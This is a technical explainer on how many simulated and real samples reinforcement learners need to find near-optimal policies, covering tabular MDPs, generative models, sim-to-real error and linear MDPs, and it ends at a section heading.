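# PAC reinforcement learning with a simulator: how many simulated and real samples are needed to find a near-optimal policy

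## What does it mean to find a good policy with a simulator and few real trials?

In reinforcement learning, a learner makes a sequence of decisions in an environment, sees what happens and how much reward it collects, and tries to find a policy, or rule for acting, that collects as much reward as possible. The main difficulty is usually getting enough data. Training a physical robot from scratch typically takes more attempts than anyone can run, as Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, so engineers often train a policy in a simulator first and then move it to the robot. PAC ("probably approximately correct") reinforcement learning is the theory of how many attempts a learner needs before it can return a near-optimal policy with high confidence. With a simulator, the question becomes how many of those attempts have to be real.

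### A puck, two kinds of push, three steps

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has S states, A actions, a reward for each state and action, and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the episodic version, in which each attempt lasts H steps before the process restarts, and rewards and transition probabilities may change from step to step.

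This toy example uses invented numbers and is loosely based on a task in which Wagenmaker and colleagues had a real robot arm push a puck. The puck can be at Start, at Short (just before the target), on Target, or Off the table. The robot can tap it or shove it.

| Puck is at | Push | Where the puck ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Start | tap | Short with probability 0.8, otherwise still at Start |
| Start | shove | Target with probability 0.5, otherwise Off |
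| Short | tap | Target with probability 0.9, otherwise still at Short |
| Short | shove | Target with probability 0.1, otherwise Off |
| Target or Off | either | stays where it is |

An episode has H = 3 steps. The robot pushes at steps 1 and 2, and at step 3 it collects a reward of 1 if the puck lies on Target. The expected reward is therefore the probability that the puck lies on Target at step 3.

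A policy π is a rule that picks an action for each state and step. Its value V_h^π(s) is the expected reward still to come when the learner is in state s at step h and follows π from there. The Q-function Q_h^π(s, a) is the same quantity, except that the learner takes action a first and follows π only afterwards. A star marks the best achievable values, and these satisfy the Bellman equations:

Q⋆_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_s′ P_h(s′ | s, a) · V⋆_{h+1}(s′)

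V⋆_h(s) = max over a of Q⋆_h(s, a)

with V⋆ equal to zero after the last step. To solve them, start at the end and work backwards. At step 3 the value is 1 on Target and 0 elsewhere. At step 2, a tap from Short is worth 0.9. From Start a tap is worth nothing, because the puck can no longer arrive in time, while a shove is worth 0.5. At step 1 a tap is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 and a shove is worth 0.5. So the best policy taps first, taps again if the puck moved, and gambles on a shove if it stuck. The right action at Start differs between step 1 and step 2, which is why policies in episodic problems have to depend on the step.

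Much of the literature works with problems that have no fixed end. There a discount factor γ below 1 gives weight γᵗ to a reward t steps ahead. With rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1−γ), a quantity that goes by the name of effective horizon and plays the part of H. The Bellman equation turns into

Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q⋆(s′, a′)

and a policy that ignores the time step is good enough. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any first guess shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ each round. A computer therefore gets close to Q⋆ after a number of rounds proportional to the effective horizon, up to a logarithm, however many states there are.

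This arithmetic requires no samples because it assumes the table is known. The learner doesn't have the table. Chen and colleagues make the mild assumption that the learner knows the rewards, but it has to learn the transition probabilities by trying actions.

### The PAC guarantee

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) give a clean version of the definition in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*. For any ε and δ between 0 and 1, the algorithm must return a policy π̂ such that

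V(π̂) ≥ V⋆ − ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Its sample complexity is a function n(ε, δ), the number of episodes that suffices for this.

The tolerance ε limits how far the learned policy can fall below the optimum. In the puck problem, a robot that always taps succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is exactly 0.1 below the optimum. That policy is good enough for ε = 0.1 but not for ε = 0.05, which also requires the learner to discover what to do with a stuck puck, and the puck gets stuck in only one trial out of five. A smaller ε therefore requires data about rarer situations and enough samples to tell closer alternatives apart. The other tolerance, δ, is the allowed probability of failing because of unlucky data, such as when a shove that works half the time works eight times in the first ten. Typical bounds on the number of samples grow like log(1/δ) and 1/ε², so reducing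 ε usually raises the bound much more than reducing δ by the same factor.

The definition varies between papers in two ways that matter when comparing results. The first is where π̂ must perform well. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, require π̂ to be within ε of optimal from every state, whereas episodic results usually guarantee this only from the start. A learner that can sample any state can meet the stronger requirement, but one that has to travel from the start cannot learn about states it never reaches. The second is the benchmark. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) compare π̂ with the best policy in a given class, which may not contain an optimal policy.

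### Why low regret is a different goal

The PAC guarantee covers only the policy the learner returns at the end. If the robot knocks a puck off the table during learning, that trial counts as one sample, the same as a success. Two other criteria measure performance during learning. Let Δ_k be the gap between the optimal value and the value of the policy the learner uses in episode k. Regret after K episodes is the sum Δ_1 + … + Δ_K. An older PAC criterion, often called PAC-MDP, bounds the number of times the learner acts more than ε below optimal over an unlimited run. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) uses the episodic form, which counts the episodes with Δ_k above ε.

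They show that neither a finite mistake count nor low regret implies the other. An algorithm with a finite mistake count can stop improving at ε/2 below optimal, so that its regret grows in proportion to K. An algorithm with low regret can keep making serious mistakes at ever longer intervals. No algorithm can achieve both sublinear expected regret and a finite mistake count for small ε, even in a problem with one state and two actions. This is because a learner that eventually stops trying the second action cannot find out if that action is better.

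Judging a learner only by the policy it returns makes sense for a robot in a laboratory. This is hard to justify for a hospital that assigns treatments, because it ignores the patients treated during learning. Regret or the number of mistakes is closer to what the hospital wants to measure.

A regret bound is still useful for finding a good policy. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) spell out the conversion in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* Run the low-regret algorithm for K episodes, pick one of the K policies it used uniformly at random, and return that one. The expected gap of the pick is the regret divided by K. By Markov's inequality, the gap exceeds three times that average with probability at most 1/3. So with probability at least 2/3,

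V⋆ − V(π̂) ≤ 3 · Regret(K) / K.

For UCB-VI, an algorithm that plans with deliberately optimistic estimates, Chen and colleagues give a regret of about √(SAH³K), up to logarithms and for large K. With this regret, the right-hand side is about 3√(SAH³/K), which drops below ε once K is on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes.

Repetition can raise a success rate of 2/3 to 1 − δ. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to repeat the whole experiment about 3 log(1/δ) times, estimate the value of each candidate policy by running it, and keep the best. Five independent repetitions all fail with probability at most (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. The test runs add relatively few episodes, because estimating one policy's value to within ε takes on the order of H²/ε² episodes, fewer than learning requires by a factor of about SAH.

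In this report, PAC always means finding one good policy after a finite run, as it does for Jin and colleagues. Dann and colleagues instead count mistakes over an endless run, so their proof that no regret bound yields a finite PAC bound doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues' result.

A method for finding an ε-optimal policy can also be used to limit regret, though less efficiently than an algorithm designed for that purpose. The learner spends some episodes finding the policy, then uses it in all remaining episodes. If finding it takes about 1/ε² samples, the best choice of ε gives regret that grows like the number of samples to the power 2/3, compared with the power 1/2 for an algorithm designed to minimize regret. Exploring first is therefore wasteful when every episode counts, but it is sensible when the goal is only a good final policy.

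### What a "sample" is

Sample-complexity bounds from different papers are hard to compare because the authors count different things. There are three choices to check.

A sample may be an episode or a single transition, and an episode contains H transitions. Chen and colleagues report a bound of SAH⁴/ε² samples for UCB-VI, counted in transitions. Jin and colleagues report the same expression for their best variant of Q-learning, which updates Q-values directly without storing a table of transition probabilities, but their conversion formula implies that they count episodes. In common units, the Q-learning bound is therefore larger by a factor of H, as expected from a regret bound that is larger by √H.

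Rewards are scaled so that either each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the total can reach H, or the total itself lies between 0 and 1. An error of 0.1 is stricter on the first scale, where it is only 0.1/H of the maximum total. Dividing the rewards and ε by H converts the first scale to the second. But the second scale also allows a single step to give the entire reward, as in the puck task, and a bound proved for rewards of at most 1/H per step doesn't automatically cover that case.

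Transition probabilities may stay the same throughout the episode or change with the step. If they change, the learner must estimate H transition tables, and the bound usually gains another factor of H. Some papers include the step in the state. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) assumes that each state occurs at only one step, so "Start at step 1" and "Start at step 2" are different states and S already includes the factor of H.

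The table below applies these conversions to the UCB-VI rate for the puck problem (S = 4, A = 2, H = 3), with a tolerated loss of 0.1 in success probability.

| Convention | Order of the bound | Puck problem |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes; step rewards up to 1; transitions change with the step | SAH³/ε² | 21,600 |
| The same, counted in transitions | SAH⁴/ε² | 64,800 |
| Episodes; rewards and ε divided by H | SAH/ε² | 21,600, with ε = 0.033 |
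| Episodes; a separate state for each step | SAH²/ε² | 21,600, with S = 12 |
| Episodes; the same transitions at every step | SAH²/ε² | 7,200 |

The last two rows use the same formula but differ by a factor of three. Only the last row reflects an easier problem, because the learner can pool its data across steps. All the figures omit constants and logarithms and describe the hardest problem of this size, so they are not a forecast for this particular puck. They still help show why people want a simulator.

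For discounted problems, 1/(1−γ) replaces the horizon H. To convert a discounted result to the episodic setting, Jin and colleagues set 1 − γ = 1/H and give the discounted problem SH states.

### How the learner may touch the environment

The number of samples also depends on where the learner can start sampling. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari distinguish several kinds of access, three of which can be ordered from weakest to strongest.

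Online access is the weakest kind. The learner chooses a policy, runs it from the start state and watches the episode. To find out what a shove does at Short, the robot must first get the puck there with a tap, which may fail.

With a local simulator, the learner can also return to any state it has already visited and continue from there. Once the puck has been at Short, the robot can restart with the puck at Short any number of times.

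A generative model is stronger still, because the learner can choose any state and action, visited or not, and receive a next state drawn from the true transition probabilities. If those probabilities change from step to step, the learner also specifies the step, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*. Each query yields one transition, so a fair comparison with online learning counts transitions for both.

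A learner with stronger access can always imitate weaker access, for example by generating an episode one query at a time. Any algorithm for weaker access therefore also works with stronger access, and impossibility results carry over in the other direction. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this to extend a negative result from generative models to local simulators and online access. Without some restriction on the MDP or on the policies under consideration, no algorithm can solve the PAC problem efficiently with any of the three. The theory therefore always assumes some structure, such as few enough states to list, or transitions that are linear in a vector of features. The learner either knows these features (a linear MDP) or has to learn them (a low-rank MDP).

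The combination lock, an old example that Jin and colleagues recall, shows how much a learner's access to the environment can matter. In each of the first H/2 steps, one of A actions keeps the learner in a special state, and any other action removes it for the rest of the episode. Only a learner that stays in throughout gets a reward. Guessing at random succeeds with probability A^(−H/2), which is about one in a million with two actions and 40 steps. A learner with a generative model can query the special state at each step and see which action is right. The example somewhat overstates the disadvantage of online learning, because it defeats random exploration, while algorithms such as UCB-VI, which deliberately explore what they haven't tried, need only polynomially many episodes.

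### Two things called a simulator

"Simulator" is a common name for the generative model. Chi and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably, and others use "simulator" for any environment that the learner can reset at will. A simulator in this sense samples from the true transition probabilities, so every sample is as good as a real one and all samples count equally in the bound.

Roboticists use "simulator" differently, to mean a physics program that runs fast, costs almost nothing to run and gets some of the physics wrong. One reason Chi and colleagues give for studying generative models is that people have built simulators for complex real environments. That is fair, but when the samples come from a physics engine, the theorems guarantee only that the policy is ε-optimal in that engine, not that it will perform well on a real robot.

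To ask that question properly one needs a measure of how wrong the simulator is. The usual choice is total-variation distance. For two probability distributions P and Q over next states, it is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ · Σ_s′ |P(s′) − Q(s′)|

This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The simulator error ε_sim is the largest such distance over all states, actions and steps.

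Suppose the puck simulator gets the friction wrong. It matches the real table except that a shove from Start reaches Target with probability 0.95 instead of 0.5. Then ε_sim = ½ · (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45. In the simulator, shoving at once succeeds with probability 0.95 and tapping first succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.91, so the simulator's best policy is to shove. On the real table, that policy succeeds with probability 0.5, while the best policy, tapping first, succeeds with probability 0.82. Something similar happened in the puck task of Wagenmaker and colleagues, where the policy trained in simulation to solve the task failed in all six real trials.

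Because ε_sim is a maximum, a large error at one state-action pair makes it large, even if no sensible policy ever uses that pair. Jiang instead counts the state-action pairs whose total-variation error exceeds a threshold ξ. By that measure the puck simulator is nearly perfect, with a single wrong pair (or one per step, if each step has its own states).

The problem with two budgets is then as follows. There are two MDPs, M_real and M_sim, with the same states, actions, rewards, start state and horizon. Their transition probabilities P_real and P_sim differ by at most ε_sim. The learner may draw as many samples from M_sim as it likes, and at most T from M_real. It must return a policy π̂ such that

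V_real(π̂) ≥ V⋆_real − ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The aim is to make T as small as possible. The guarantee and the benchmark V⋆_real both refer to the real environment, and the simulator only provides information, which doesn't count toward T. This is essentially the formulation of Wagenmaker and colleagues, who don't assume that the learner knows ε_sim and let it run only ordinary episodes in the simulator, without resets. Jiang's earlier version puts even fewer limits on simulation. His learner has an oracle that returns the optimal policy of any model it specifies, and it alternates between consulting the oracle, collecting real episodes and correcting the model.

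Both versions leave out many of the problems that arise in moving from simulation to reality. Wagenmaker and colleagues give the example of perception. Real camera images differ from simulated ones, but the formulation assumes that the learner observes the same states in both settings. Differences in dynamics, such as unmodelled contact forces, are still common enough to justify a theory that covers them alone.

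The number of real samples the learner needs, T, lies between zero, where it deploys the simulator's best policy untested, and the number it would need with no simulator. If the puck robot's owner knew that the friction was wrong, and that it affected only the shove from Start, a few dozen real shoves would be enough to correct the simulator, and the computer could then compute a good policy. But the learner doesn't know which rows of the table are wrong, and finding them in a large table can take as many real samples as learning from scratch.

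## How many samples does an exact simulator need when the states can be listed?

We can calculate how many real samples a simulator saves only if we know how many the learner would need without it. This number is simplest to calculate with a generative model and few enough states to keep in a table, because the learner doesn't have to explore and the problem is purely statistical. Most of the results concern discounted problems with rewards between 0 and 1. The running example has S = 100 states, A = 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Values can reach 1/(1−γ) = 10, so an error of ε is 1% of the maximum.

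### Estimate the table, then plan in it

The obvious method is to draw N next states for each of the SA state-action pairs and let P̂(s′ | s, a) be the fraction of those N draws that equal s′. The learner then solves the Bellman equations with P̂ in place of P and returns the resulting policy. This takes N · SA samples.

One option is to choose N large enough that every row of P̂ is accurate in total variation. Jamieson's lecture slides, *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, work through this case as a warm-up. A row has S entries, so N has to grow in proportion to S, and the total comes to about S²A/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples, or 40 billion in the example. This gives the learner accurate values for every policy at once, which is far more than it needs to find a near-optimal one.

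Planning uses a row only to average the values of the next states. Write (PV)(s, a) for the average Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), and put hats on quantities computed in the empirical model. Subtracting the empirical Bellman equation from the true one gives

Q⋆ − Q̂⋆ = γ(P − P̂)V⋆ + γP̂(V⋆ − V̂⋆)

The first term is the sampling error from a single step. The second is an average of the errors at later states, so it is at most γ times the largest error anywhere. Solving for the largest error,

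max |Q⋆ − Q̂⋆| ≤ γ/(1−γ) · max |(P − P̂)V⋆|

V⋆ is defined by the true environment, so it doesn't depend on the draws. For each state-action pair, P̂V⋆ is therefore an average of N independent numbers between 0 and 1/(1−γ). By Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, all SA averages are within about 1/(1−γ) · √(log(SA/δ)/N) of their true means, with probability 1 − δ. The error in Q⋆ is then at most about 1/(1−γ)² · √(log(SA/δ)/N). Setting this equal to ε gives a total of SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples up to logarithmic factors, or 400 million in the example. Requiring accurate averages only for V⋆ reduces the total by a factor of S.

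### Why the horizon factor is a cube

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of V⋆, so it allows for the next state's value to swing between 0 and 1/(1−γ) at every step. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012) noticed in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* that such large swings can't keep happening. The total discounted reward of an episode is at most 1/(1−γ), which limits how much randomness the steps can contribute in total.

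Their proof replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which depends on the variance. Let σ²(s, a) be the variance of V(s′) when s′ is drawn from P(· | s, a). The sampling error at (s, a) is then about σ(s, a)/√N, plus a smaller term. These errors add up along the path that a policy π follows, so the proof must bound the expected sum of γᵗσ(s_t, a_t).

Now let W(s, a) be the variance of the total discounted reward from (s, a) onwards. It satisfies an equation of its own:

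W(s, a) = γ²σ²(s, a) + γ² · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · W(s′, π(s′))

This has the form of a Bellman equation, with γ²σ² as the reward and γ² as the discount factor. Unrolling it shows that the discounted sum of the step variances equals W, which is at most 1/(1−γ)². Only about 1/(1−γ) steps matter, so a typical step has a variance of about 1/(1−γ), where the cruder argument allowed 1/(1−γ)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the standard deviations then add up to at most about 1/(1−γ)^1.5. The error in Q⋆ becomes 1/(1−γ)^1.5 · 1/√N, and the total number of samples is

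SA/((1−γ)³ε²), up to constants and logarithms.

The full proof takes more steps because the errors accumulate under the estimated transition probabilities, not the true ones. In the example, the formula gives 400 × 1,000 × 100 = 40 million samples, or 100,000 for each state-action pair.

That figure shows how the requirement scales, but it is a poor guide to how many samples to draw. The theorem of Azar and colleagues has an explicit constant of 68 and a factor log(12SA/δ), which for δ = 0.05 bring the total to about 31 billion. The Hoeffding argument needs only about 6 billion, using the constants in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2020). Both totals are for an effective horizon of 10, and the theorem's sharper scaling gives the smaller total only when the effective horizon exceeds about 40.

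### Why no algorithm can do better

The matching lower bound comes from bandit problems, which have a single state and several actions, or "arms", that each give a random reward with an unknown mean. To find the best arm, a learner has to try every arm often enough to distinguish its mean from the others'.

Azar and colleagues build MDPs out of such problems. In each decision state, every action leads to its own room. A room gives a reward of 1 per step, and at each step the learner stays there with probability p and otherwise moves to a state that gives no reward forever. The value of choosing a room is γ/(1−γp). Suppose one room might have a slightly higher probability of staying, p + α. The difference applies at every step of the stay, so α only has to be about (1−γ)²ε to change the room's value by 2ε. A learner that can't find the better room then can't return an ε-optimal policy.

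With γ = 0.9, their construction has p ≈ 0.963, and a room has value 6.75. Raising p to 0.967 raises the value to about 6.96. Distinguishing two probabilities that differ by α takes on the order of p(1−p)/α² draws, times a logarithmic factor. Here p(1−p)/α² is about 1,900. In general, 1−p is proportional to 1−γ and α is proportional to (1−γ)²ε, so the count per room scales as (1−γ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²) = 1/((1−γ)³ε²). Draws from one room give no information about another, so the total is this count multiplied by the number of state-action pairs.

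The upper and lower bounds therefore depend on S, A, ε and γ in the same way, but the constant is 68 in the upper bound and 1/8100 in the lower bound. Azar and colleagues proved the lower bound for estimating Q⋆, and Chi and colleagues state it for returning an ε-optimal policy.

Some popular algorithms don't reach this rate. With a generative model, plain Q-learning needs SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples to estimate Q⋆, and Chi and colleagues report a lower bound for the algorithm itself, so a better analysis can't remove the extra factor of 1/(1−γ). They attribute this factor to the maximum over actions, which tends to select actions whose values are overestimated because of noise. With only one action, there is no maximum to take, and the same update rule reaches the cubic rate. A variance-reduced version of Q-learning also reaches it.

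### From a good estimate to a good policy

A policy based on an estimate of Q⋆ can lose more than the estimate's error. If Q̂ is within ε of Q⋆, the policy that picks the action with the highest Q̂ may choose an action that is 2ε worse than the best one. It can make that mistake at every step, so the total loss can reach 2ε/(1−γ). Offsetting this with a more precise estimate of Q⋆ multiplies the number of samples by 1/(1−γ)², which raises it from 40 million to 4 billion.

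Agarwal and colleagues proved that the policy that is optimal in the empirical model is already ε-optimal in the true one after SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, for any ε up to 1/√(1−γ). A more complicated algorithm by Sidford and colleagues had reached the same rate in 2018, for ε up to 1. The newer result shows that earlier bounds for the simple method were higher only because the proofs were loose.

The proof was hard because the learner picks its policy based on how well it performs in P̂. The estimated values V̂⋆ depend on the same draws as P̂, so neither Hoeffding's nor Bernstein's inequality applies to (P − P̂)V̂⋆. One solution is to show that P̂ estimates the value of every policy accurately, but earlier proofs that did this needed at least on the order of S²A samples.

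Agarwal and colleagues break the dependence one state at a time. For each state s, they copy the empirical model but make s a state that is never left, with a constant reward that gives it a total value of u. The values in this copy don't depend on the draws at s, so Bernstein's inequality applies to those draws. If u equals V̂⋆(s), the copy has the same values as the empirical model. V̂⋆(s) isn't known in advance, but a grid of about 1/(1−γ)² candidates for u gets close enough, because changing u changes the values by at most the same amount. The bound depends only logarithmically on the size of the grid.

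The theorem holds for any planning algorithm that solves the empirical model to within about (1−γ)ε. The tolerance must be this small because planning errors still grow with the horizon, but meeting it takes more computation and no extra samples.

| What the learner gets | Order of the number of samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate values for every policy | S²A/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 40 billion |
| Q⋆ within ε, using only the range of V⋆ | SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 400 million |
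| Q⋆ within ε, using the variance of V⋆ | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 40 million |
| An ε-optimal policy, by way of a more precise Q⋆ | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | 4 billion |
| An ε-optimal policy, by the argument of Agarwal and colleagues | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 40 million |

### Planning in a model that is still wrong

The number of draws per state-action pair, 1/((1−γ)³ε²), depends on S only through a logarithm. Suppose the example had a million states instead of 100, and some action led to each of them with equal probability. The learner would still make about 100,000 draws for that action, which can reach at most a tenth of the possible next states. The total-variation distance between the estimated row and the true one would then be at least 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, so the empirical model's simulator error ε_sim would be close to the largest possible.

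The estimated model is still good enough for planning. The average of V⋆ over 100,000 draws typically lies within 0.02 of its true mean, because the errors in the individual entries are random and mostly cancel. Total variation covers every event, including those chosen after seeing the draws, while planning depends mainly on one function that is fixed beforehand. Agarwal and colleagues show that, in general, the learner needs fewer samples than the table has entries once ε² exceeds 1/((1−γ)³S).

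These results do not apply to a physics engine with the wrong friction. Its errors are systematic, so they may not cancel, and drawing more samples from it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong dynamics.

The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues applies only with at least about 1/(1−γ)² draws per state-action pair. Their proof bounds the error x through the inequality x ≤ a + αx, where α is about 1/((1−γ)√N) and N is the number of draws per pair. This inequality limits x only when α is below 1. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, lowered the threshold to about 1/(1−γ) draws per pair. With γ = 0.99, this reduces it from 10,000 to 100, ignoring logarithmic factors. The threshold can't be lowered further, because with fewer draws no algorithm can guarantee a policy better than a random guess.

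They expand the error to higher order instead of relying on that single inequality. Before planning, the learner also adds a tiny random bonus to the reward of each state-action pair. This breaks near-ties, so one policy is clearly the best in the empirical model and they can separate it from the draws in the proof. In a second version, the learner leaves the rewards unchanged and takes the lowest-numbered action whose estimated value is within a small random margin of the best. Neither version needs extra samples. Chi and colleagues say the bonus is meant to make the analysis easier, so it may well be unnecessary in practice.

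Breaking the "sample size barrier" has limited practical benefit. With γ = 0.99, values run up to 100, and the result newly covers tolerances between 10 and 100. Earlier results already applied to finding a policy within 1% of the optimum. The new result matters for long horizons and very little data, where even a mediocre policy would be progress.

Episodic problems don't need the bonus, because the planner works backwards from the last step. The values it uses at step h depend only on draws from later steps, so they are independent of the draws at step h. Li, Wei and colleagues show that H³/ε² draws are enough for each state, action and step, for any ε up to H. When the transition probabilities change with the step, there are SAH such combinations, so the total is SAH⁴/ε² draws.

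### What the learner loses without a generative model

A learner with only online access has to plan its exploration. UCB-VI does this by adding a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. Ignoring constants, its regret over K episodes is at most √(SAH³K) + H³S²A, and the first term dominates only when K is large. With S = 100, A = 4 and H = 10, reducing the average regret per episode to ε = 0.1 takes 40 million episodes for the first term and 400 million for the second.

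Chi and colleagues describe a later algorithm, Monotonic Value Propagation, that removes the second term. It also uses bonuses, but it recomputes its model only when the number of visits to some state, action and step reaches a power of two. The proof then has to account for far fewer versions of the model, which makes the bound much tighter. The algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, or SAH⁴/ε² transitions, for any ε up to H.

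That is the same order as with a generative model, 400 million transitions in this example. In the worst case, then, being able to jump to any state reduces the number of samples by at most constant and logarithmic factors. Rare states are hard to find online, but the learner needs only rough estimates of them. If every policy reaches a state with probability at most 1/1000, that state contributes at most a thousandth of its error to the value from the start. The generative-model method estimates that state as accurately as all the others because its guarantee covers every starting state.

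A generative model does make learning simpler. The learner can collect all its samples in one batch, in any order or in parallel, and pass the result to any planner. It needs no exploration bonuses or intermediate policies. For discounted problems, the online case is also less well understood, and Chi and colleagues say that researchers have not fully settled it.

The powers of H also depend on the conventions. When the transitions are the same at every step and the total reward is at most 1, earlier algorithms needed about SA/ε² episodes for small ε, times powers of log H. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, removed H from the number of episodes, but their bounds are (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ episodes online, or S⁶A⁴/ε³ batches of H queries each with a generative model. For 100 states and 4 actions, even the second figure is above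 10¹⁷, so the result is of theoretical rather than practical interest. It shows that long tasks in this setting don't inherently need more episodes than short ones, although the number of transitions still grows with the horizon.

### Problems easier than the worst case

All these bounds are for the hardest problem of a given size. Most problems are easier, because many actions are so bad that a few tries rule them out. An instance-dependent bound replaces S, A and H with a quantity computed from the particular MDP, typically from how much worse the other actions are than the best one and how easily the learner can reach the states where it has to compare them.

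*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) studies online learners that must identify the exact best policy, so ε = 0. Worst-case bounds are infinite in this setting, but a single MDP with a unique best policy requires only finitely many episodes on average. The learner must rule out every rival MDP in which a different policy would be best. For a given exploration policy, the hardest rival to rule out is the one against which it gathers the least expected evidence per episode, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let Γ be the most evidence per episode that any exploration policy can gather against its hardest rival. Every algorithm with error probability δ needs at least about log(1/δ)/Γ episodes on average.

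Their algorithm, PIPS, comes close to playing this game directly. In each episode it computes the best policy for the data so far, then samples MDPs from a widened posterior distribution until it finds one in which that policy isn't optimal. It explores where this MDP and the current estimate differ most. It stops when the policy is optimal in all of a large number of sampled MDPs. As δ goes to zero, the average number of episodes matches the lower bound, including the constant.

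Kone and Jamieson compared PIPS with three other algorithms on three small test problems. PIPS had its largest lead on a problem where the learner must first take inferior actions to reach the states it needs to learn about. An algorithm built for low regret avoids such actions. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and colleagues had proved in 2022 that low-regret algorithms can't be optimal on every instance, so converting regret bounds to PAC bounds can waste many samples on particular problems, even though it is harmless in the worst case.

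PIPS has been proven optimal only for very small δ, and the theorem assumes a unique best policy. It doesn't establish how many episodes the algorithm needs at an ordinary confidence level such as 95%, where terms that don't grow with log(1/δ) may dominate. Kone and Jamieson give a modified version for ε above zero, but they don't prove that it is optimal.

### When the states can't be listed

Every worst-case bound so far grows at least in proportion to SA. A robot that sees camera images has far too many states for that, and *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* puts numbers on the negative result for problems without structure. If the total reward is at most 1 and the learner must compete with the best policy in a class Π, then for some classes it needs on the order of

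min(A^H, |Π|, SA)/ε² samples,

even with a generative model. Online learners can nearly match this, using a different simple method for each quantity in the minimum. To get |Π|/ε², run every policy in the class about 1/ε² times and keep the best. To get SA/ε², learn the table.

The A^H/ε² method is importance sampling. The learner plays uniformly random actions and, for each policy, averages the rewards of the episodes in which those actions agreed with the policy. The actions agree over a whole episode with probability A^(−H), which gives the factor A^H. The learner uses the same episodes for all policies, so the number of episodes needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the policy class.

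With four actions and 20 steps, A^H is about a trillion. A policy class described by 100 yes-or-no parameters has about 10³⁰ members. In the worst case, any algorithm that learns from camera images, over a long task and with a flexible policy class, therefore needs an impractical number of samples. The difficulty is the same as in the lower bound of Azar and colleagues, where draws from one room carried no information about any other. To do better, the learner needs an assumption that relates the states, so that a sample from one also gives information about the rest.

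## How many samples are needed when the features of a linear MDP are known?

The most common assumption of this kind is linearity. Each state-action pair has a feature vector φ(s, a) of d numbers, which is given before learning starts, and the transition probabilities are linear in this vector. The bounds on the number of samples then depend on d instead of S and A.

### The definition, and why it helps

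Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, call an episodic MDP linear if, at every step h,

P_h(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ_h(s′)⟩ and r_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h⟩

Here ⟨x, y⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The learner knows φ but not θ_h or μ_h, where μ_h gives d numbers for every possible next state. To fix the scale, φ(s, a) has length at most 1, and θ_h and the sum of μ_h(s′) over all s′ each have length at most √d.

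A linear MDP is easiest to picture when the features are d probabilities that add up to 1. The next-state distribution for each state-action pair is then a mixture of d basic distributions, with the known features as weights. Suppose each push of a puck makes it stick, slide or fly off, and an engineer knows how likely each of these is for every position and push, but not where the puck lands. Then d = 3, even with a million positions. But where a sliding puck lands can't depend on where it started, because the starting position affects only the three probabilities. Jin and colleagues concede that the linear MDP assumption could be strong in practice.

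What it buys is that every policy's Q-function is linear in φ. To see this, insert the definition into the Bellman equation for a policy π:

Q_h^π(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h⟩ + Σ_s′ ⟨φ(s, a), μ_h(s′)⟩ · V_{h+1}^π(s′) = ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩

with w = θ_h + Σ_s′ μ_h(s′) · V_{h+1}^π(s′)

The vector w doesn't depend on s or a, so d numbers describe the whole Q-function at step h. Nothing in this argument is special to V^π. The average of any function of the next state is linear in φ, and the algorithms below rely on that stronger fact. (Linearity of Q⋆ alone is a much weaker assumption and much harder to exploit.)

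A tabular MDP is a special case of a linear MDP. Each state-action pair gets its own coordinate, so φ(s, a) has a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere. Then μ_h(s′) lists the probabilities of reaching s′ from each pair, and d = SA. The puck problem with four positions and two pushes has d = 8. A smaller d requires knowledge of the environment. For example, the row P(· | s, a) can always serve as the feature vector for the transitions, which gives d = S = 4, but writing down those features requires already knowing the transition probabilities.

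### Least-squares value iteration

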